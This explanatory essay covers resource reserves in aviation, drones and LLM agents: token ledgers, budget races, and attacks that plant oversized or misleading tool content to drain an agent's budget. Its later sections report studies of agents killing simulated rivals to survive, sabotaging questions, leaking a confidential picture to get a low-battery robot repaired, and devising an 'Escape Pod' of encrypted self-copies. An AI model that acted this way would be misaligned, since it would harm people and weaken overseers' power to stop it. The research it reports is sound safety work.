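Aviation law sets minimum fuel reserves in minutes of flight. A US pilot flying an aeroplane by sight must take off with enough fuel to reach the first planned landing place and then fly for another 30 minutes at normal cruising speed, or 45 minutes at night. For flight on instruments, the reserve is 45 minutes after reaching the destination and, where the rules require one, an alternate airport. International standards require jet airliners to carry fuel for the trip, for unexpected extra consumption and for a diversion, plus a final reserve that would let the aircraft circle 1,500 feet above an airfield for 30 minutes.

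These minutes cover errors and delays that the pilot cannot predict, such as a blocked runway, a second approach or a wind stronger than forecast. They provide flying time more reliably than distance, because a headwind shortens an aircraft's range, as it does a drone's.

The basic US fuel-reserve rule applies before take-off, so a pilot may lawfully use the reserve once in the air. This makes the rule a precondition for the flight, not an invariant. The international standard for airlines also applies in flight, requiring a crew that expects to land with less than the final reserve to declare a fuel emergency. Controllers then give the aircraft priority so it can reach a safe landing place sooner.

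Investigators have found each of the three conditions missing when aircraft ran out of fuel. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 with faulty fuel gauges took off with less than half the fuel it needed, because staff had confused pounds with kilograms when they calculated the load. This measurement failure left the aircraft without fuel in flight, but the crew glided to a disused airfield and nobody died. In 1990 an Avianca Boeing 707 used up its reserve during 77 minutes of holding on the way to New York, then crashed after a failed approach, killing 73 people. The delays had changed how much fuel the flight needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew's fuel management and its failure to declare an emergency. Declaring one was the only override that might have got the aircraft to the runway in time.

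In 2016 a LaMia airliner crashed near Medellín, killing 71 people, on a flight whose planned duration equalled the aircraft's total endurance. The operator had ignored the legally required fuel reserve. That requirement depends on people to enforce it, and the NTSB's 2017 safety alert *Flying on Empty* suggests that this is its main weakness. The alert reports more than 50 fuel-management accidents a year in US general aviation, and attributes nearly all of them at least partly to people's decisions rather than to faults in the fuel system.

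A small drone could not meet the same standard, because 30 minutes of flight at 200 watts takes 100 watt-hours, twice what the 50-watt-hour battery in the earlier examples holds. US small-drone rules instead require the pilot to check before take-off that the drone has enough power for the intended flight. In the European Union, flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, unless they fit a standard scenario. The general rules do not set a fixed number of reserve minutes, so the size of the reserve depends on the operator and the software.

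### Drones that ran low on charge

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has published several cases in which a drone's low-battery rule failed or took effect too late to prevent an accident:

| Place and date | What happened | Condition that failed | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keith, 2018 | The charge reading was too high, and the motors stopped in the air | Measurement | Little time for one |
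| Poole, 2020 | Wind carried the drone away, and it landed automatically against a house | Known flows, then a reachable place of safety | Impossible after contact was lost |
| Henley, 2022 | The battery failed on the way back | Measurement before take-off | A lower warning level made things worse |
| Garstang, 2022 | The battery drained rapidly, and the drone struck a person | Not determined | The pilot lost control |
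| Kettering, 2025 | An automatic return hit power lines | A safe route home | Came too late |
| Willington, 2025 | The pilot cancelled an automatic return and hit a power line | A safe route home | Did not prevent a collision |

The Poole accident is the clearest example of wind preventing a drone's return. The AAIB found that during a police operation, the wind at 400 feet exceeded the forecast, the manufacturer's limit and the drone's restricted top speed. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* adds that one of the two batteries had disconnected shortly after take-off, which had reduced that top speed. A drone cannot fly home against a wind faster than its top speed, however much charge it has. The drone drifted out of sight and lost contact. Its low-battery rule then made it land while it still had power, which is better than falling, but the rule could not choose a clear place to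 land.

About five minutes into the flight at Keith, the drone detected a low voltage and began to land, while its reported state of charge was still too high. The AAIB reports that the motors stopped seventeen seconds later, at a height of 25 metres. This is a good argument for monitoring both voltage and estimated charge, and acting on the more pessimistic reading.

At the Henley Royal Regatta, a camera drone gave its low-voltage warning at a height of 50 metres and lost power before it could get back. It fell onto an occupied boat, injuring nobody. The AAIB found that the warning was set below the manufacturer's recommended voltage. CHIRP, a UK charity that publishes safety reports, notes that the pilot had not replaced the batteries as intended and had probably not checked their voltage before take-off. With the recommended setting, the pilot might have landed safely. The lower setting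 only delayed the warning, whereas InSight's team weakened a rule openly and for a known benefit.

The Garstang drone detected a rapid loss of battery power and started an immediate landing, but it descended erratically and struck a person not involved in the flight. The AAIB could not determine the cause. It suggested that the pilot might have noticed an unexpected rate of discharge during the initial control checks and abandoned the flight. An alarm that compares energy use with the expected rate is meant to detect such a discharge.

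In the two 2025 accidents, which involved the same model of drone, an automatic return led to one collision and a pilot's override led to the other. At Kettering on 16 October, the pilot was already flying the drone back at low level when its low battery triggered an automatic return. The drone climbed and hit overhead power lines before the pilot could cancel the return, the AAIB (2026) records. At Willington on 1 December, during a night search for a missing person, the pilot cancelled the automatic return, flew the drone manually and hit a power line that nobody had seen, according to separate AAIB (2026) records.

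These two cases do not show that pilots should always leave the automatic return on, or always cancel it. The records contain no evidence that either drone had too little charge to get back. Each drone lacked a clear path, and the software had no data on where the wires were, nor did the pilot know. A return-plan check like gatekeeper's could have helped only if the drone's sensors had detected the wires or its map had included them. An earlier warning would also help, by giving the pilot more time to choose a route before the software chose one.

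These records are also weaker evidence than the Poole investigation because they rest largely on what the operator reported, and the AAIB states that it cannot assure their accuracy.

### Failures without a rate

Case reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because published records rarely include drones that return on a low battery and land normally. InSight's recovery in January 2022 was recorded because a large team was monitoring one expensive machine. The Mars record is unusually complete, but it covers only three machines here, all working beyond their planned missions.

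UK police drone use has been partly counted. DroneXL (2026) reports more than 26,000 deployments between October 2024 and March 2025, but also that police safety records are scattered across personal drives. Dividing the two 2025 low-battery accidents by that number would not give a meaningful accident rate, because the accidents happened after that period, other accidents may be missing from the records, and a deployment may last five minutes or an hour.

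Calculating a failure rate for the rule itself would require another count, the number of times a low battery triggered it. Five failures would be a rate of 1% if the rule had acted 500 times, but 0.01% if it had acted 50,000 times. Drones that log their flights could supply this count along with flight hours, if operators collected logs from uneventful flights as well as from accidents.

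## Spending limits on software agents, tested and in use

A software agent can keep running up charges until the account funding it reaches its limit. Ordinary monitoring often misses this because an agent that calls a language model in a loop keeps running normally. CNCF's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), by practitioners who had run agents in production for months, describes agents that repeat the same question and cost far more than usual without crashing. A spending ledger can limit such losses, but how well it works depends on whether it reserves money before each call or only records the cost afterwards.

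### Dividing 100,000 tokens among three sub-agents

Under Ye and Tan's rules, a parent agent first holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of its budget, and then divides the rest among its sub-agents. It can divide by estimated difficulty, equally if the difficulty can't be estimated, or by request, up to a cap. When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent tokens join the reserve in a shared pool, which the parent can use to help a sub-agent that needs more.

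Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens for a market report. It keeps 10,000 and gives 40,000 to a researcher, 30,000 to an analyst and 20,000 to a writer, who work one after another. The table shows the ledger in thousands of tokens.

| Event | Spent | Set aside for a call in progress | Held by sub-agents | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent hands out the shares | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Researcher starts a call | 0 | 8 | 82 | 10 |
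| The call ends | 6.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 10 |
| Researcher finishes, having used 28 | 28 | 0 | 50 | 22 |
| Analyst asks for 8 more | 28 | 0 | 58 | 14 |
| Analyst finishes, having used 38 | 66 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Writer finishes, having used 15 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Every row adds up to 100. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) writes this balance as an equation, with one more term for a pool set aside for recovery after a failure. The equation looks like a robot's energy account, but it holds only if every call goes through the ledger. No term may be negative, so the equation implies the spending limit, which is that the amount spent can never exceed the total.

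### Reserving before a call and settling after it

A ledger can stop a call from going over the budget if it works in four steps:

1. It counts the tokens in the request and adds the longest answer the model may give.
2. If the sub-agent has less than this maximum left, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it sets the maximum aside, so that no other call can use it.
4. When the call ends, it records the actual cost and returns the rest.

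The researcher's request in the example contains 6,000 tokens and allows an answer of up to 2,000, so the ledger sets aside 8,000. The answer takes 700 tokens, and the ledger returns the other 1,300. If only 7,500 tokens had remained, the ledger would have refused the call, even though it needed only 6,700.

An agent therefore needs more tokens to finish a job than it will spend. For each call, Chen and colleagues add the tokens already spent to the amount set aside for that call. The largest of these sums is the smallest share that lets the agent finish. Suppose three calls use 3,000, 4,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the ledger sets aside 8,000 for each. The sums are 8,000, 11,000 and 15,000, so the agent needs 15,000 tokens for a job that uses 9,000. This minimum share corresponds to the task energy that a robot's energy tank needs at the start.

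### Agent Contracts on 70 coding problems

Ye and Tan published Agent Contracts in January 2026 and tested it on 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and another ran it against test cases and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. With a contract, they had up to 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six model calls, and they saw how much of the budget remained. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

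| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90% and made it far more predictable. A few of the runs without a contract had used enormous numbers of tokens. With the contract, the standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200.

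The 50,000-token limit cannot have caused any of this saving, because with that average and spread, no run among the 70 can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from limiting rounds and calls and from telling the agents about their budget. The number of calls halved, but the tokens per call fell to about a fifth, so the agents also wrote less or carried shorter histories from call to call. The experiment is good evidence for limiting retries, but it provides almost no evidence about how a token ledger performs when the tokens run out.

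The contract may also have reduced the agents' success rate. They solved 37 of the 70 problems with it and 42 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample was too small to rule out a real loss. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16.

Another of Ye and Tan's experiments suggests that tight limits do reduce success. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. But a limit can also help an agent finish a task. In a test on 24 crisis messages, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract delivered the message.

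All these tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small Google models with training data up to January 2025. Much stronger models now exist, and their success rates and token use would probably be quite different.

### A rule kept in 50 trials and a share overspent by 40%

Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter agent sharing at most 100,000 tokens. Their combined shares never exceeded this limit, which is expected because the software checks the sum against the limit before it hands out any tokens. The 50 successes show that the check works, and a correct program would pass any number of trials with any model.

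In one trial, however, an agent with a 40,000-token share used 56,000 tokens before the monitor halted it. The monitor can act only between calls, so the agent was presumably still below 40,000 when it started its last call, which would mean that call used more than 16,000 tokens.

Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement, and the monitor did prevent further calls. But the allocation rule applies to the tokens a parent hands out, while the owner pays for the tokens the agents use. In the market-report example, a researcher agent that used 56,000 tokens would bring the total to 106,000 if the others used their full shares. A reserve of 10,000 or even 15,000 would not cover the excess. If all three agents exceeded their shares by 40%, they would use 126,000 tokens without breaking the allocation rule.

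If a system checks spending only after each call, every agent can exceed its share by almost one full call. When a call can use up to 20,000 tokens, three agents could together overspend by nearly 60,000, and a reserve to cover that would leave only 40,000 of a 100,000-token budget to share out. Setting aside the maximum before each call ties up much less of the budget, because it prevents the overspending and most of the amount set aside is returned within seconds.

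The Agent Contracts software can also work this way. In a later comparison in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), it blocked the call that would have exceeded a two-cent limit.

### How Khan collected 63 overruns

*Token Budgets*, from June 2026, catalogues 63 confirmed overruns in 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. Khan chose agent-building projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each project also needed a budget setting or a fault report about excessive cost. He then searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and found 167 candidates.

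He kept 110 of them. Besides the 63 overruns, these include 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases. Each entry quotes the original report.

A second person independently coded the entries as a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. The two coders agreed on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. This agreement supports the labels, but it doesn't directly support the figure of 63, which comes from a separate grouping that the second coder did not score. The coders agreed much less on the cause of each problem (kappa = 0.44), so the catalogue's breakdown by cause is only a rough guide. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries.

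One user reported the largest loss, about 2,150 dollars. Another user spent 235 dollars in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which repeatedly tried to shorten its conversation history. In a third case, a component meant to observe the agent used as many as 2 million tokens in one call.

The catalogue gives no failure rate, because Khan looked for projects with budget problems and then for reports of those problems, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. He also examined 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found candidate cases in 12. The problem is therefore unlikely to be confined to a few badly written projects, but 12 in 20 is a share of projects, not of runs, and only one person coded the cases.

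Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two, but he found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. The same selection explains this finding too, because a fault report usually begins with a user who has lost money, so the catalogue would seldom include a prevented overrun.

### Three sub-agents that spend the same money

Eleven of the 110 entries involve delegation. A typical fault is a *race*, in which several sub-agents check a shared budget before any has recorded its spending. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents that simultaneously called Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The shared budget was 60 thousandths of a cent, the estimate for each call was 31, and each call actually cost 23.

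Without protection, all three sub-agents read a budget of 60, calculated that 31 would fit, and made their calls, spending 69 in total. A *lock* prevents this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and set money aside. With the lock, the first sub-agent set aside 31, which left 29, so the program refused the other two.

| Program | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
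|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The model ran without random variation, so the 30 runs of each program were nearly identical. They show how the fault works but not how often it occurs. Counting only violations can also mislead, because the program in the third row stayed within budget by doing nothing.

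The programs with separate shares used Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Khan wrote the budget as a value that a program cannot copy and cannot use after passing it on. If a programmer tries to give the same budget to two sub-agents, the program does not compile. A program therefore cannot spend the same dollar twice, just as a machine cannot use the same joule twice. Unlike energy, the budget is not fully conserved, because a program can lose it without spending it, but such a loss only makes the agent spend less.

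For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well as the Rust program when both used the same cost estimates. The Rust version protects against a programmer who forgets the lock, but only within one running program, so two servers that each hold a copy of the budget can still spend it twice. Most of the catalogue's incidents come from Python projects, which would have to rewrite their code to use the Rust protection.

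### What existing tools limit

Agent software usually comes with some limits. Ye and Tan examined eight widely used frameworks, and all could limit the number of rounds and the running time. None had a rule that kept sub-agents' shares within a parent's budget.

A limit on rounds is a poor substitute for a limit on money, because one round can cost far more than another. In Khan's tests, some agents with round limits spent more than ten times a cap of about half a cent. Tools that tracked cost did better, but they checked it after each call, so they let one call too many through. On a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, five existing tools all broke a two-cent cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's program never did. He also ran his program 160 times with varying randomness in the model's answers, which makes the runs more independent, and again found no violation.

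Providers can also cap a customer's whole account. The customer's software cannot bypass such a cap, so it makes a good outer limit. But an account cap cannot divide money among the agents in one session or cover several providers at once. Khan recommends using both the program's own ledger and a provider's cap around it.

### When the reserved maximum is wrong

Reservation works only if a request cannot cost more than the amount set aside. Khan's default method estimates the length of a request from its size in bytes and adds a safety margin. On average, it set aside 6.2 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the reserved amount close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

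Reserving a large margin for each call leaves money unused. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Almost a fifth of the budget remained, but this was less than the program had to reserve for another call. Without a cap, all 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents.

Hidden reasoning can make the estimate too low. Some models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and providers charge for it even when the user never sees it. According to Khan, the limit on answer length does not reliably cover this text. If the researcher's model produced 5,000 hidden tokens in addition to its 700-token answer, the call would use 11,700 tokens, 3,700 more than the 8,000 set aside. For such models, Khan advises relying first on the provider's own controls on reasoning and using the ledger as a backup. This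 gap in the guarantee is serious because reasoning models do much of the demanding work given to agents.

The ledger can also record the wrong cost after a call. Providers sometimes leave items out of their usage reports, and they may never report the usage of a call that a user cancels halfway. The recorded cost is also too low if the price rises during a session and the ledger still uses the old one. As with a drone's faulty charge reading, correct arithmetic does not help when the measurement is wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that the provider counts correctly and enforces the limit on output. If a call still costs more than the amount set aside, their system stops the run, and they no longer claim that the total limit holds.

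### Where the 47,000-dollar story came from

Ye and Tan open their paper with the best-known overrun, a loop that reportedly cost $47,000. Two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Ye and Tan cite a TechStartups article of 14 November 2025 by Teja Kusireddy, which Goryachev describes as a report of Kusireddy's own account.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, which was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is promotional. It gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 and leave more than $21,000 of the $47,000 total unexplained. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a republished first-person summary, repeats the total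 and the figures for the first and last weeks without explaining the difference.

Later versions are even less reliable. *Your Agent Loops Forever* (2026) credits the story to someone on Reddit. A version on DEV Community gives the agents names, which are described as only illustrative.

The story therefore seems to come from one first-person account by people with a product to sell, and none of these versions includes an invoice or a usage log. Such a loop is entirely plausible, since Khan's catalogue contains many smaller ones. But the reported loss is about 22 times the largest he found, and the story should count as an unverified anecdote, not a measure of how much such failures cost.

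### Inputs that make an agent waste tokens

The overruns described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. An agent reads web pages, documents and tool results, and an attacker who controls any of these can add material that makes the agent use more tokens. Added length alone raises the cost, because an agent usually resends its whole conversation to the model with every call. An extra 5,000 tokens that stay in the conversation for ten more calls add 50,000 tokens to the bill.

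Chen and colleagues tested a defence against such attacks in November 2026. A trusted program outside the agent divides the task into steps and gives each step a single grant of tokens, based on what similar steps used in normal runs. Retrying a step or renaming it does not bring a new grant. The program also checks whether a step is complete, for example by looking up the customer's order, instead of relying on the agent's report. A separate pool, which cannot be refilled, holds 10% of the total budget and covers at most three attempts to recover from interruptions.

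They compared this system with an agent that had the same list of steps but none of the protections, on 127 test tasks such as airline and retail customer service. The table gives results for Qwen3.8-Flash, one of their two models, at the highest strength of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected / protected | Tasks completed, unprotected / protected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 / 179,800 | 76% / 76% |
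| Misleading text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 / 212,800 | 57% / 43% |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 / about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with protection |
| False error messages | 218,300 / 207,200 | 43% / 48% |

The protection added almost no overhead in normal use, and it saved the most tokens where the unprotected agent wasted the most. It cut token use by 77% against oversized results, and by about 74% with the other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. False error messages raised the unprotected agent's token use by only about a fifth, so there was little to save. They mainly made tasks fail, which a spending limit cannot prevent.

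Misleading text exposed the drawback of a firm limit. The protected agent spent less but completed fewer tasks, because an attacker who cannot run up the bill can still use up the budget and stop the work. The recovery pool reduced this problem considerably:

| Attack, averaged over all strengths | Completed without recovery | Completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | 21% | 58% |
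| Oversized tool result | 23% | 64% |
| False error messages | 31% | 55% |

This is strong evidence that a system should not simply halt at the limit. The recovery attempts used less than 40% of the pool under every attack.

The study shows less about which parts of the defence matter. The unprotected agent had no token limit, so a simple cap on total tokens or on the size of a tool result might have achieved much of the same saving. The study also used the same attacks with and without the defence, but a real attacker could study the limits and try to exhaust the budget of one important step.

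### What a budget does not limit

A ledger does not stop actions that use few resources but do great harm. In Chen and colleagues' system, a tool call that uses no model tokens does not reduce the token budget. Separate limits cover the number and duration of such calls, but a single call can delete a database. An agent with 1,000 tokens left can place a $10,000 order if its only budget is in tokens.

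Separate budgets help guard against an expensive purchase. Ye and Tan's contracts can limit tokens, web searches, computing time and money independently, and the monitor halts the agent when any of them runs out. Such budgets don't help stop an agent from deleting a database, because the deletion uses almost none of these resources.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that allows an action only if the agent has permission to perform that operation on that resource, the operation falls within the current task, a fixed policy or a person allows it, and the budget covers it. An agent that may only read customer orders therefore cannot delete one, however many tokens it has left. In Zhang's own tests, the system blocked all 119 unauthorised actions and allowed all 119 permitted ones. Zhang presents these figures as a description of the tested setup, not as general rates.

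Stopping an agent can also do harm. Suppose an agent moving a passenger to another flight cancels the old booking, then runs out of budget before it can make the new one. The passenger is left without a seat even though the ledger kept spending within the limit.

The remedy is a reserve floor like the drone's. If making the new booking may take 9,000 tokens, the agent should cancel the old one only when at least 9,000 will remain afterwards. A warning at 80% of the budget is as crude as a fixed battery percentage, because the amount needed depends on how far the agent is from a safe place to stop. Making the new booking first would be better still, if the airline allows it, because the passenger would still have a flight if the agent stopped between the two steps.

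If an agent sends a payment and its program crashes before the bank replies, the payment may or may not have gone through, and sending it again could pay the bill twice. Zhang's system records each action before taking it. After a crash, it marks any action without a confirmed result as unknown and does not repeat it without checking. If the outside service can provide a receipt, the system can use it to find out what happened. Chen and colleagues also forbid a retry until their program has checked the order or account, and they keep the tokens for the unresolved call reserved in the meantime.

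Neither system can undo an action such as sending an email that someone has already read. An agent on a limited budget should therefore finish the work that might fail, including any checks and approvals, before it takes a step it cannot undo.

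## How language-model agents behave when a resource runs low

A ledger can block a call regardless of what the agent writes. People can also rely on the agent to manage a reserve, by asking it to keep some of its budget or by putting it in a setting where it stops working when a resource runs out. The safety rule then depends partly on the agent's judgement. For example, a household robot may have to keep its battery above 20%. A program outside the language model can send the robot to its charger in time, or the model can receive the rule as an instruction and work out how to follow it.

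The instruction doesn't specify the means, so the robot might abandon a delivery, keep another robot off the charger, or try to stop someone from unplugging it. It doesn't need a wish to survive, because keeping itself running is part of following the instruction. One reply is that an agent has less reason to hoard when its target is bounded (get enough, then stop) than when it has to maximise a quantity. Researchers have tested both ideas, though many of their prompts mention survival or death.

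### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of a society that gathers food. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and each food source supplied 50. Agents died if they ran out of energy. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

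In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and the grid contained no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other one immediately. No action could raise the pair's total of 40 units. But the agents could see only the squares around them, so extra steps may have seemed useful for finding food.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some had a safe route. The researchers told the others that their route led through poison and that any agent stepping on the poison would "die soon".

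| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
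| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were apparently six trials of each kind. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The row for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain, because the paper's text describes the opposite effect for the two prompts.

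Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models survival-oriented habits, and that larger models are more aggressive. The second conclusion fits the table poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. A general survival instinct should also show up in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly avoided the poison, yet it never attacked and usually shared its energy.

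Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal in the food test, but their prompt strongly suggested that the aim was to survive. It described running out of energy as death, listed "attack and kill" as a way to get more, and counted the "steps survived". A model that has to choose an action with no other goal may reasonably infer that it should stay alive. The researchers found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but they do not report replacing "die" with something neutral, such as "leave the simulation".

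They also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". In response, one agent announced an attack with the words "No hard feelings". Because the prompt asked for feelings, such a message is not evidence of an emotion or a drive.

### Is it wrong to refuse the poison?

Avoiding the poison was a reasonable reading of the task. An agent that dies on the way cannot collect the treasure, and the warning did not make clear whether the agent would have time to reach it. The three models that always followed the task advanced only about 7 squares on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one. They may have died before reaching the treasure.

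The agents also had no way to ask whether the treasure was worth losing a robot. The argument for putting survival first in long deployments favours refusing, but it is weaker when the task is a rescue. A refusal would be much more worrying if the instructions had said that the loss was acceptable and the agent had hidden its decision, but neither was the case in this test.

### What agents do when told to survive

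In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli and a fourth colleague made thinking itself use up energy. Five small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions for 30 rounds, and each text they generated cost

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model with 4 billion parameters used 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and one with 9 billion used 45. Correct answers earned 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy shut down until another agent donated some. In the prompt, the researchers made survival the main motivation and told each agent to maximise either its own energy or the group's total. They ran each version five times.

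| | Maximise own energy | Maximise the group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Gemma4-E4B's actions that were donations | 0% | 29% |
| Runs in which Gemma4-E4B shut down | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average rounds Qwen3-8B stayed active | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Average rounds Qwen3.5-9B stayed active | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Under the group goal, agents gave away energy they needed to keep running, even though the prompt told them to survive. This is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct that overrides other goals. The donations were probably also a mistake, because almost all went to the two largest models, which earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent. Donating to them therefore tended to lower the total the agents were supposed to maximise.

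Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint because, unlike an attack in Sugarscape, sabotage gave the agent no energy. However, agents with the selfish goal more often recommended the same question to several rivals while avoiding it themselves, which would make the rivals split the reward.

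In a case study in *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent that worked properly under normal conditions misbehaved when the researchers told it that it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money. The paper links this to a self-preservation characteristic in the model. But the threat also makes profit more urgent, so a fair test would need a comparison with an agent that faces the same losses but no threat of dismissal. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation with less prompting, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents die when their food reaches zero but receive no advice on strategy, cooperation or survival.

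### Twelve weeks on a real budget

Deployed agents are a useful check on simulations, because simulated hunger has no real consequences for a model and the game sentence suggests that behaviour can change with the description of the setting. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using newer models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model call reduced a real budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death.

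The researchers also removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then started more activity on their own, but none earned enough to cover its costs. After the initial 600 dollars, the researchers introduced an allowance of 15 dollars a day. One agent sold a book of its essays for 5 dollars.

Masumori and colleagues report no harmful escalation, resource capture or attempt to escape containment so far. The agents responded to falling budgets mainly by saving, waiting and changing how they tried to earn money. This is encouraging because the setup promoted self-preservation far more than an ordinary deployment would. However, the allowance relieved the scarcity, people monitored the agents and could stop them, and the study had no comparison group.

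The result also depends on what counts as harmful. The agents developed an "Escape Pod" scheme, in which an encrypted copy of an agent may move elsewhere once the others agree that its host machine has died. The researchers describe this as mutual aid, but a company that needed to be able to switch off an agent permanently would probably consider it a serious problem, even if no agent ever used it.

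### A robot that could not dock

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used language models to direct a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. Each of six models had five trials at each of six tasks, which included finding a package, delivering butter and returning to the charger. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest completion rate of the models, at 40%, while people steering the robot through a web page reached 95%. These scores do not measure how the models behave when the battery is low, because the robot started every trial with enough charge.

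The low-battery episode happened earlier, during development, when the charging dock malfunctioned while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was directing the robot. The model kept receiving the same command to dock. Its first replies were sensible. It reported that the battery was at 19% and not charging, and after the second failure it recommended that a person check the dock. After more than 20 attempts, it was producing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session and a musical about docking.

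The jokes about consciousness and anxiety do not show that the model was conscious or anxious, because a model that imitates and exaggerates its own recent text could produce the same escalation. This model had received one short command repeatedly with no new information, and it numbered its attempts, which suggests that its earlier replies were still in the conversation. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failure.

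The practical failure was that nothing ended the loop. The robot was using about 13 watts, based on the reported voltage and current, so each useless attempt also drained the battery. A simple external rule could have stopped the attempts after two failures, called a person and shut down everything but the radio.

Sharrock and colleagues later created a similar situation on purpose. They made a model believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have recognised the document as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but told the person where the laptop was after he offered to come and close it. They do not report making the same requests with a full battery, so the low charge may not have affected either response.

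Some models also drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. These accidents are relevant to the poison test because an owner would certainly want a robot to refuse the stairs, but would be unlikely to call that refusal a survival instinct.

### Enough, then stop

If an agent's reward is its energy x, taking another unit always increases the reward. If the reward is −(x − 100)², it peaks at x = 100, and taking more lowers it. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) cites Pihlakas's argument that such bounded targets lower the stakes of each objective and reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour.

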